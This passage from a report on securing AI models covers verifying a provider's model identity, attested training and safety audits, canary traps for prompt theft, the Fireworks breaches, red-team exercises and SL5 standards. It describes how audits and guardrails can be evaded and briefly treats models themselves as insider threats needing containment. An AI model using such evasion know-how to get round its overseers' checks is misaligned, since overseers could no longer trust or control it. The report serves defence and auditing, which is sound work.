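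Checking only part of the calculation saves time but weakens the guarantee. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divided a 70-billion-parameter model's calculation into 163 chunks and proved five of them, three chosen at random. If a provider altered one ordinary chunk, the three random checks would catch it about 2 percent of the time. Replacing the whole model would be much harder to hide, since nearly every chunk would be wrong. The proofs took 21 minutes for a context of eight tokens. Running the model in the exact whole-number arithmetic that the proofs required took far longer, and the published proportions imply a total of at least 13 hours.

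| | Statistical test | Enclave attestation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a pass shows | The test found no clear difference from the genuine model | Attested software loaded weights with a known hash | The committed weights produced this answer |
| What it relies on | Genuine answers or weights for comparison, and a provider that can't spot the tests | The chipmaker, the software and whoever can open the server | The mathematics and the published commitment |
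| Cost | Under $0.16 in fees for 200 or 250 requests | About 1 to 15 percent of output in these tests | About 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens at 32 billion parameters |
| Largest model shown | Commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra, size undisclosed | 397 billion parameters, in a speed test | 32 billion in full, and a much larger mixture of experts |
| Who can start it | The customer | The provider | The provider |

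For now, the hospital's best choice is probably attestation, checked with regular statistical tests. Full cryptographic proofs are still too slow to run for every letter, but a provider could produce them for a random sample or a disputed answer.

### Attested claims about training

The hospital can't learn from a model's hash how the model was trained or tested. PAL\*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) also produces attestation evidence about training and testing. It runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100 GPU. During training, it hashes the data, the settings, the model's design, the tokenizer and the finished weights, and the processor signs the hashes together with the GPU's evidence. For an evaluation, it hashes the model, the test questions and the score. The hospital can then check that a model was trained on a particular dataset, or got a particular score,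 without seeing the data or the weights.

Large datasets often don't fit in the enclave's memory, so they stay on a disk where someone could change a record just before the program reads it. Therefore, when PAL\*M reads a record, it hashes the record together with its position in the dataset. Training reads the records in random order, so the system multiplies the hashes and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. If three records hash to 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6, whatever the order. If someone changes a record so that its hash is 4 instead of 5, the remainder becomes 7.

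The reported overhead was under 11 percent for common operations, but 38 and 43 percent for two jobs that read a dataset from disk. These figures are the extra time as a share of the new total running time. The two jobs took 60 and 74 percent longer than they originally did. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested fine-tuning and evaluation on models with up to 8 billion parameters, but the model they trained from scratch had 124 million.

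Cryptographic proofs of training also exist. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 16 to 131 seconds to prove a single 512-token challenge for models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

PAL\*M's evidence, like a provenance record, is as valid for a poisoned dataset as for a clean one. A dishonest developer could also do most of the training elsewhere and attest only the last round of fine-tuning, so a buyer should ask for evidence for every stage, from the original data to the model that serves requests. PAL\*M assumes nobody physically attacks the hardware.

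### Attested safety tests and filters

An auditor may want to keep test questions secret so that the developer can't train the model to pass, while the developer wants to keep the weights secret from the auditor. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues' *Attestable Audits* (2025), both sides encrypt their files for an enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed result with the hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave loads the weights only if their hash matches the published one. Before the audit, an enclave can also quantize the model and record which original it came from.

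The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the full-precision model on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's 21.7-fold figure matches the cost of the processor without an enclave relative to the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times.

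A developer could still train a model to behave well on anything that looks like a test. The design also allows the developer to have a quantized version audited and then serve the original. The evidence would correctly show that the quantized version came from the original, but the two may behave differently. In the prototype's general knowledge test, the 4-bit model scored 51.4 percent and the full-precision model scored 58.9 percent, though they also ran with different context sizes.

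*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to show that a safety filter ran. The developer puts a public filter program in an enclave and then loads its own private agent. Every request and answer passes through the filter program, and the enclave signs a hash of the request and answer along with its measurement. In simulated attacks, verification caught every change to the filter's code, the evidence or the answer.

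Running in the enclave made the filter and the agent 25 to 38 percent slower, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about 18.5 times as much, because the enclave needed more memory.

The filter can be wrong. In these tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer can study the public filter and design harmful answers that get past it. The prototype also called Llama Guard through an outside service. The enclave could prove that it had sent the request and followed the reply, but not which model had replied, so the customer had the same problem with the filter's model as with the original one. A buyer should ask whether the filter's model also runs inside an enclave. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

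### What to put in the contract

The hospital can't set up most of these protections itself. In their November survey, Zhou and colleagues counted 50 defences, 20 of which protect customers from the provider. Ten of those 20 use cryptography or special hardware and need the provider's cooperation. Customers can use six of the other ten on their own. Five of these disguise sensitive words in a prompt, and the sixth is a statistical test.

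Only 7 of the 120 studies in the survey dealt with *service integrity*, which mainly means whether the model and the bill match what the customer bought. None of the standards and laws that the survey compared, including the EU AI Act, requires providers to let customers verify this. Customers now have more statistical tests than the survey covered, because its literature search ended in June 2026 and the new relay tests appeared in October and November. They still need the provider's help for any stronger check, and they have the most bargaining power to get it before they sign a contract.

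The contract should first define the product by naming the exact model version, its number format, any adapter, and the substitutes the provider may use when it is busy. Wu and colleagues note that a disclosed fallback can be a legitimate part of a service, so a failed test may not be a breach unless the contract rules the fallback out. The contract should also require the provider to announce changes in advance, so that the hospital can repeat its own medical tests.

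The hospital then needs the right to run disguised tests, a trusted source of genuine answers for comparison, and an agreed rule for retesting after a failure. The penalty should be larger when the test is less likely to catch cheating. In the example at the start, the provider saves $45,000 a year by cheating. If one annual audit has a 95 percent chance of catching this, a penalty of about $47,000 would cancel the expected gain. API-TAIL had only a 9 percent chance of detecting one realistic substitute with 200 requests, and at that rate the penalty would have to be $500,000. Buying better tests is probably easier than getting a provider to accept a penalty that large.

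The hospital needs to check its bills separately. It can send identical requests to the provider and to the model's official service and compare the reported input token counts. Output token counts are harder to check because, with many models, customers also pay for reasoning they never see. The contract could cap the reasoning tokens for each letter, which would at least limit any overcharge.

If the provider offers attestation, the contract should specify exactly what the hashes cover. Encrypting the letters all the way to the enclave also keeps a relay in between from changing the request or the answer unnoticed.

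Disputes may come up months later, after the provider has retired the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that a public agency keep a signed, timestamped record for each grant application. The record would contain the result and hashes of the original document, the cleaned-up text the model read, the model, and the scoring rules. A hospital could require the same for each letter. If a doctor later questioned a dose in a summary, an auditor could establish which model wrote it and whether anyone changed the text afterwards, but someone with medical training would still have to decide whether the dose was right.

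## Detecting intrusions and auditing the controls

A company with all these controls still needs to know when one of them fails. A thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so the owner finds out only if something records the copying or raises an alarm.

### Logs and planted secrets

Access to the weights is fairly easy to monitor, because few programs need to read the file. Suppose the hospital company has 100 servers and restarts each of them once a week. The weight store should then record about 100 reads a week, each matching a restart that somebody ordered. Staff should investigate any read without a matching restart the same day. Prompts are much harder to monitor, since thousands may arrive every hour and almost all are legitimate.

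Each log entry should record the time, the person or program, the machine, the file's hash, the number of bytes read, and the approval that allowed the read. The weight store should send its entries straight to a separate account, where the store's administrators can't edit them, so that an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can't erase the evidence. A gap in the log should raise an alarm.

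A log helps only if someone acts on it. Google logged file transfers but did not question Linwei Ding until more than eighteen months after his first upload.

A *canary* is a planted secret, such as a key to an empty cloud account, that alerts its owner when someone tries to use it. False alarms are rare because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. The hospital company could leave canaries in an old checkpoint folder, a notebook and the experiment tracker. It could also put them on its build servers with a free tool from the security company Tracebit, described in the newsletter tl;dr sec, that adds fake Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys to build jobs. Malware like the poisoned LiteLLM releases would probably collect the canary along with the real keys.

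### Two million prompts with bait in them

The industrial security company Dragos used canaries to find out who reads the prompts that customers send to AI services. Its researchers sent about two million prompts between July and November 2026 (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Each prompt contained bait that existed nowhere else. The bait included AWS keys, hostnames, web addresses and passwords (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). The AWS keys worked but led only to empty accounts, so any use of one meant that someone had read the prompt (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

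Attackers were stealing data from three *inference providers*, companies that run models for other businesses. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them.

The largest theft happened during a few short windows in late October, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Dragos sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider in those windows, each in a single request, and the attacker took every one. The provider rejected some of these requests before they reached a model, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems.

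The attacker tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials, and tried to create new users to keep access. This activity included tens of thousands of calls to AWS. One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers at once, since a single rented server used secrets from both.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the requests stolen in the other two break-ins included some marked for *zero data retention* (ZDR). Under this setting, the provider should not routinely store a prompt after answering it. But the provider still has to receive the prompt, and an attacker already inside its systems can copy it then.

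Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI services, sellers offered the lowest prices, switched on request logging, and read the prompts they received. A seller in France took credentials from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. One of the keys the seller tried had come through a separate routing company, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers.

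Dragos also found that systems at an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the laboratory's models. They opened the links in about two thirds of the prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection". They also opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American companies hosting the laboratory's models.

OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, responded on 22 November. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting Dragos's method for regular checks and will require validation before restoring an endpoint's ZDR status.

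### What the bait can and can't prove

A login with a planted key is strong evidence of a leak, because nobody could have guessed the key. An opened link is weaker evidence, because a security program may open links automatically to check for malware. MiniMax gave roughly this explanation on 24 November, saying that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) ones, and opened some of them. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached outsiders. It has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed.

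One link does suggest that people had access to a stored prompt. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent it, someone posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had the full link.

The method can't show that a provider is safe, because a thief might want medical records and ignore the keys, or recognise them as bait. Suppose a thief copies 1 percent of a provider's requests and tries one in ten of the keys found there. Each canary key then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising an alarm, and a tester needs about 3,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of detecting the theft. The count of three providers with break-ins is therefore a minimum. It also doesn't show how common break-ins are, because Dragos did not test a random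 sample of the industry.

It can also be hard to tell which company leaked a prompt, because every company along the route can read it. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems that it couldn't identify. The bait also doesn't show how many real prompts the attackers took. Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied real prompts too, which seems right, since the providers handled those prompts alongside the bait.

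OpenRouter links to security notices from the providers Novita, Phala and Together. Together's notice is about prompts that leaked in June and July. On 1 December, OpenRouter still had not named the providers it removed, and they may not be these three.

The hospitals could use the same method by sending invented patient letters that contain canaries. If thieves copy traffic for only 30 minutes, one test letter a day, sent at a random time, has about a 2 percent chance of falling within the theft. Sending one every ten minutes guarantees that some will, and requires only 144 letters a day. The letters should include something a medical-data thief would want, such as a link to a fake patient record.

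### The Fireworks break-ins

Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, had two break-ins in October 2026. On 6 October, it discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the intruder had reached the settings for customers' evaluation jobs, where customers had stored keys and tokens. Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the credentials.

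The second break-in came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and had its own security incident on 23 October. The next day, an intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorised job. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists billing information, invoices, payment history and datasets among the data the hackers reached. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files.

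Fireworks said in its first notice that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, it said that an intruder in early October had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Early in an investigation, "no evidence" may only mean that investigators haven't looked everywhere yet. Fireworks still says it has no evidence that prompts or answers leaked, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

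Fireworks hired Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 to investigate and reported the case to law enforcement. Fireworks also replaced credentials, removed excess permissions, isolated affected systems and tightened network access. It temporarily suspended batch processing and self-service dataset transfers. Fireworks blamed the first break-in on a criminal group that makes money from LLMjacking.

Three of its customers traced incidents of their own to Fireworks:

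| Customer | What the attacker reached | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Driver's licence data, through the vendor's valid credentials | Uber cut the data connections on 9 October, the day it learned of the problem |
| Cursor, a coding company | Records of coding agents' work, through a key that Cursor had given Fireworks | Credentials in the records led to a tampered extension, which Cursor's marketplace cache served for about 11 hours on 29 October |
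| Notion, a workplace software company | Transcripts of chats with Notion's AI, from under 1 percent of workspaces | Notion disconnected Fireworks within a day of the first warning and deleted its data there |

Public statements don't confirm that one intrusion caused all three incidents. The attacker read Uber's data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks began containing the first break-in. If, on the first day, Fireworks had warned every customer whose keys it held, Uber might have cut the connection in time.

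Uber's alerts never went off, perhaps because the attacker used valid credentials. An alarm for any connection from outside the vendor's usual addresses might have worked better. A canary among Cursor's agent records might also have warned the company before 29 October.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) shows how an early assessment can change. On 2 November, Fireworks said the attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later it warned that they might also have reached customer data. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into its AI. Most of the chat transcripts had no label showing who wrote them, but a chat's contents can still identify a person.

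### What a company can undo

A quick response can stop further losses, but it can't recover information that an attacker has already copied.

| Loss | What the company can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Revoke it and issue a new one | Anything the thief did or copied with it |
| Tampered model | Restore the last trusted version and check its signature | Harmful answers it has already given |
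| Poisoned training data | Retrain from an earlier snapshot | Copies of the poisoned model that others have downloaded |
| Copied weights | Close the route the thief used | The thief's ability to run the model |
| Copied patient letters | Warn the hospitals and patients | The loss of privacy |

When responding to an intrusion, the company should revoke the attacker's access before it restores a tampered model. Otherwise, the attacker can tamper with the restored copy. The company should also save the logs and a copy of the affected machines' memory before it wipes the machines, provided that doesn't delay cutting off an active theft.

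The company should rehearse its response to an intrusion with the people who would carry it out, including at night. It could ask the engineer on duty to revoke every key that one vendor holds, and time how long this takes. It may find that nobody has a full list of the keys, or that revoking one of them shuts down the hospitals' service. Automation can shorten the work, as when Hugging Face detected and analysed its July intrusion largely with AI.

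In *adversarial testing*, or red-teaming, hired testers try to defeat the controls. They could try to steal a file of random data the size of the model's weights. At an egress limit of 1 MB a second, a 140 GB file takes about 39 hours to leave the network. If the defenders need 50 hours to notice, the limit is too high or the monitoring too slow. The testers should sometimes start with an ordinary employee's login, because a test that begins outside the network may never reach the controls against insiders.

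Commercial testers can't fully imitate a state attacker. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly exercises against strategically important AI systems. The exercises would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and insider credentials, and the companies would have to fix critical problems quickly.

### Who checks, and against what

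The hospital can't run such exercises against its supplier, so it depends on auditors and regulators. The main rules differ in how specific they are and in who checks compliance.

| Instrument | What it asks for | Who checks | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard | 43 security controls, with a focus on buildings, hardware and staff | No regulator | Voluntary |
| NIST's control overlays | Detailed controls for particular uses of AI | The organisation or an auditor it chooses | Voluntary |
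| NIST's Cyber AI profile | Broader security goals for organisations that build or use AI | The organisation or an auditor it chooses | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | A stated set of attackers to withstand, matching protections, and reports of serious breaches | The European Commission's AI Office | Voluntary to sign, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act |
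| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, which the developer must follow | The state's attorney general | Law for large frontier developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | Auditors that the companies hire | Voluntary |

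The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) came out in March and was updated in June. It is an *overlay*, a selection of controls from NIST's general security catalogue, SP 800-53, adjusted and extended for a particular purpose. Its 43 controls fall into ten families. This first version covers what a laboratory must plan years ahead to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so it isn't a full list of what SL5 requires. The earlier *SL5 Control Catalog* started from IL6, the US defence department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information.

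NIST is writing its own overlays for much more ordinary organisations, and says that using them is voluntary. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for five use cases, and NIST (2026) then published an outline of the one for using and fine-tuning *predictive AI* (systems that classify or forecast). This overlay is meant for organisations that already have NIST's "moderate" set of controls, so a company that adopted only the overlay would miss many basic protections.

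The Cyber AI profile is more strategic, as DHInsights notes. It has three areas, which the security company Darktrace describes as Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for defence) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI). An auditor can use the profile to find a missing area of work, but needs something more detailed to judge whether an egress limit is low enough.

The EU code, published in July 2025, is more useful to an auditor than SB 53 because a developer that signs it must say which attackers its security should withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. The code also calls for independent security reviews. It exempts a model if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download. Under SB 53, developers choose their own security goal, so a developer that promised weak protection and delivered it could comply.

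The EU code and SB 53 also treat theft differently. If a criminal group copies a model's weights but hasn't yet harmed anyone, a developer that signed the EU code should report the breach within five days of learning about it. SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

Under the White House timetable, AI companies' auditors may start work before they know what to check against. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards are due a month later. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, who might hesitate to upset a client. Publishing each audit's scope and unresolved findings would help outsiders judge it.

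### What laboratories promise

Developers mostly describe their security in their own terms, which makes it hard to compare their claims with outside ratings on RAND's scale.

| Developer | Stated position | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its August 2026 risk report puts state attackers with novel zero-day chains out of scope | At or just below SL3, according to the Financial Times's sources in December 2026, which Anthropic disputes |
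| OpenAI | No commitment to specific security measures, even for models that significantly raise the risk of biological or chemical terrorism, according to Nevo in 2025 | At or just below SL3, according to the same Financial Times sources |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, according to Nevo in 2025 | No separate rating in the same story |

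Nevo points out that SL2 doesn't protect against crime syndicates or insiders, which makes it a weak commitment for a model with such dangerous abilities. DeepMind's actual security may be better than its commitment, and both companies may have changed their policies since. Thiergart thought in May 2025 that a few advanced laboratories might already be doing some SL4 work, while some others were at a much lower level.

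The dispute about Anthropic is only over SL3. Nobody involved claims that a leading laboratory can withstand a determined state. An independent audit with a published scope could settle much of the disagreement.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

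A six-week delay is long enough to replace old credentials, remove unused permissions or run an attack exercise, but not to build a new data centre. An auditor should ask what security work Anthropic planned for the delay and whether it finished that work before training began.

### Should laboratories have to reach SL5 early?

The best argument for starting now is that construction, hardware orders and staff vetting take years. The SL5 standard's schedule runs for two to three years from its publication in 2026. On the same schedule, a laboratory that began in 2028 would finish in 2030 or 2031. If its models became critical to national security before then, extra spending could not make up for all the lost time.

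Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, also argues that companies will spend too little on security if left alone. A company bears only part of the harm when a foreign state steals its model or plants a backdoor for use in a war. A company that spends heavily on security may also lose ground to competitors that don't.

Thiergart adds that SL5 would still matter if China caught up, because the main danger might then be sabotage. Once AI systems do much of AI research, a laboratory that lost a few weeks to sabotage might never regain its position. Thiergart also wants developers to treat their own models as possible insider threats. He thinks strong containment could gain time, though it could not hold a superintelligent system indefinitely.

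Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them. According to Nevo, no existing building or security plan allows full use of frontier AI while also defending it against the most capable states. Even after spending that much, a laboratory could make only a plausible claim to be secure, because nobody can test a defence against every secret method a state might have.

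SL5 could also slow research a great deal. Besides the problems with clearances and divided knowledge, laboratories would have to simplify their training systems radically, and Thiergart lists how to do this as an open problem. Chips and other equipment would still come from foreign suppliers, because there isn't time to move production. It is also uncertain whether a model could keep serving users at SL5, and if it couldn't serve the public, it would earn much less money to pay for its protection.

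These objections are strong against requiring laboratories to operate at SL5 today, but much weaker against preparing for it. The task force behind the standard wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 without having to use it immediately. Nevo suggests starting with small government-backed facilities that run models but don't train them, which would show whether the designs work before anyone builds at full scale. Thiergart suggests rewarding security with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

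Governments could therefore require plans and fund the slowest work now, then decide later which models need the full protection. The hospital company doesn't need SL5 and would get more from meeting SL3 properly, since its most likely attackers are criminals and insiders.

### Evidence to ask for

Besides a company's written policy, an auditor needs records of what happened and should repeat some tests in person. David argues that neither a SOC 2 badge, which a company gets after an outside audit of its general controls, nor a promise of zero data retention is enough to show that a vendor is safe. The customer also has to know what data and keys the vendor holds and what else they can reach.

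If 2 percent of accesses to model weights lack an approval, a random sample of 25 accesses has only about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them. A program can compare every access with its approval, so the auditor should ask for the complete log. The auditor should also choose the tests without warning the staff who run the controls.

| Control | Evidence to ask for | Test to run |
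|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The owner, hash and location of every copy of the weights, from live storage settings | Search for large files that aren't on the list |
| Least privilege | Current permissions and when each was last used | Check whether former employees' accounts still work |
| Two-person approval | The requester, approver and reason for each access to weights | Ask one administrator to change the permission list alone |
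| Egress limits | The total permitted rate and the smallest copy worth stealing | Send out a dummy file and time the response |
| Training data | Source records, and snapshot hashes that a separate administrator holds | Change one document in a test copy and see whether training stops |
| Pipeline | Package lock files, scanner results and network rules | Submit a harmless file that tries to contact an outside address |
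| Signatures | The expected signers and a record of rejected models | Offer a server an unsigned model, then an outdated signed one |
| Enclaves | Firmware versions, debug settings and records of who opened each server | Inspect a machine that the auditor chooses |
| Attestation and key release | Reference values, their expiry dates and who approved them | Present old evidence and see whether the key server refuses it |
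| Limits on copying through the interface | Usage caps, suspended accounts and the rate of false alarms | Spread test requests across several linked accounts |
| Model identity | The exact version in the contract and the hash the enclave loaded | Send disguised test letters and compare the answers |
| Vendors | Every key and dataset each vendor holds | Use a vendor's test key from an unapproved address |
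| Detection | When each alarm went off and when someone responded | Use a canary key in the middle of the night |
| Response | Times and problems from the last rehearsal | Have the staff on duty revoke a vendor's access and restore a model |
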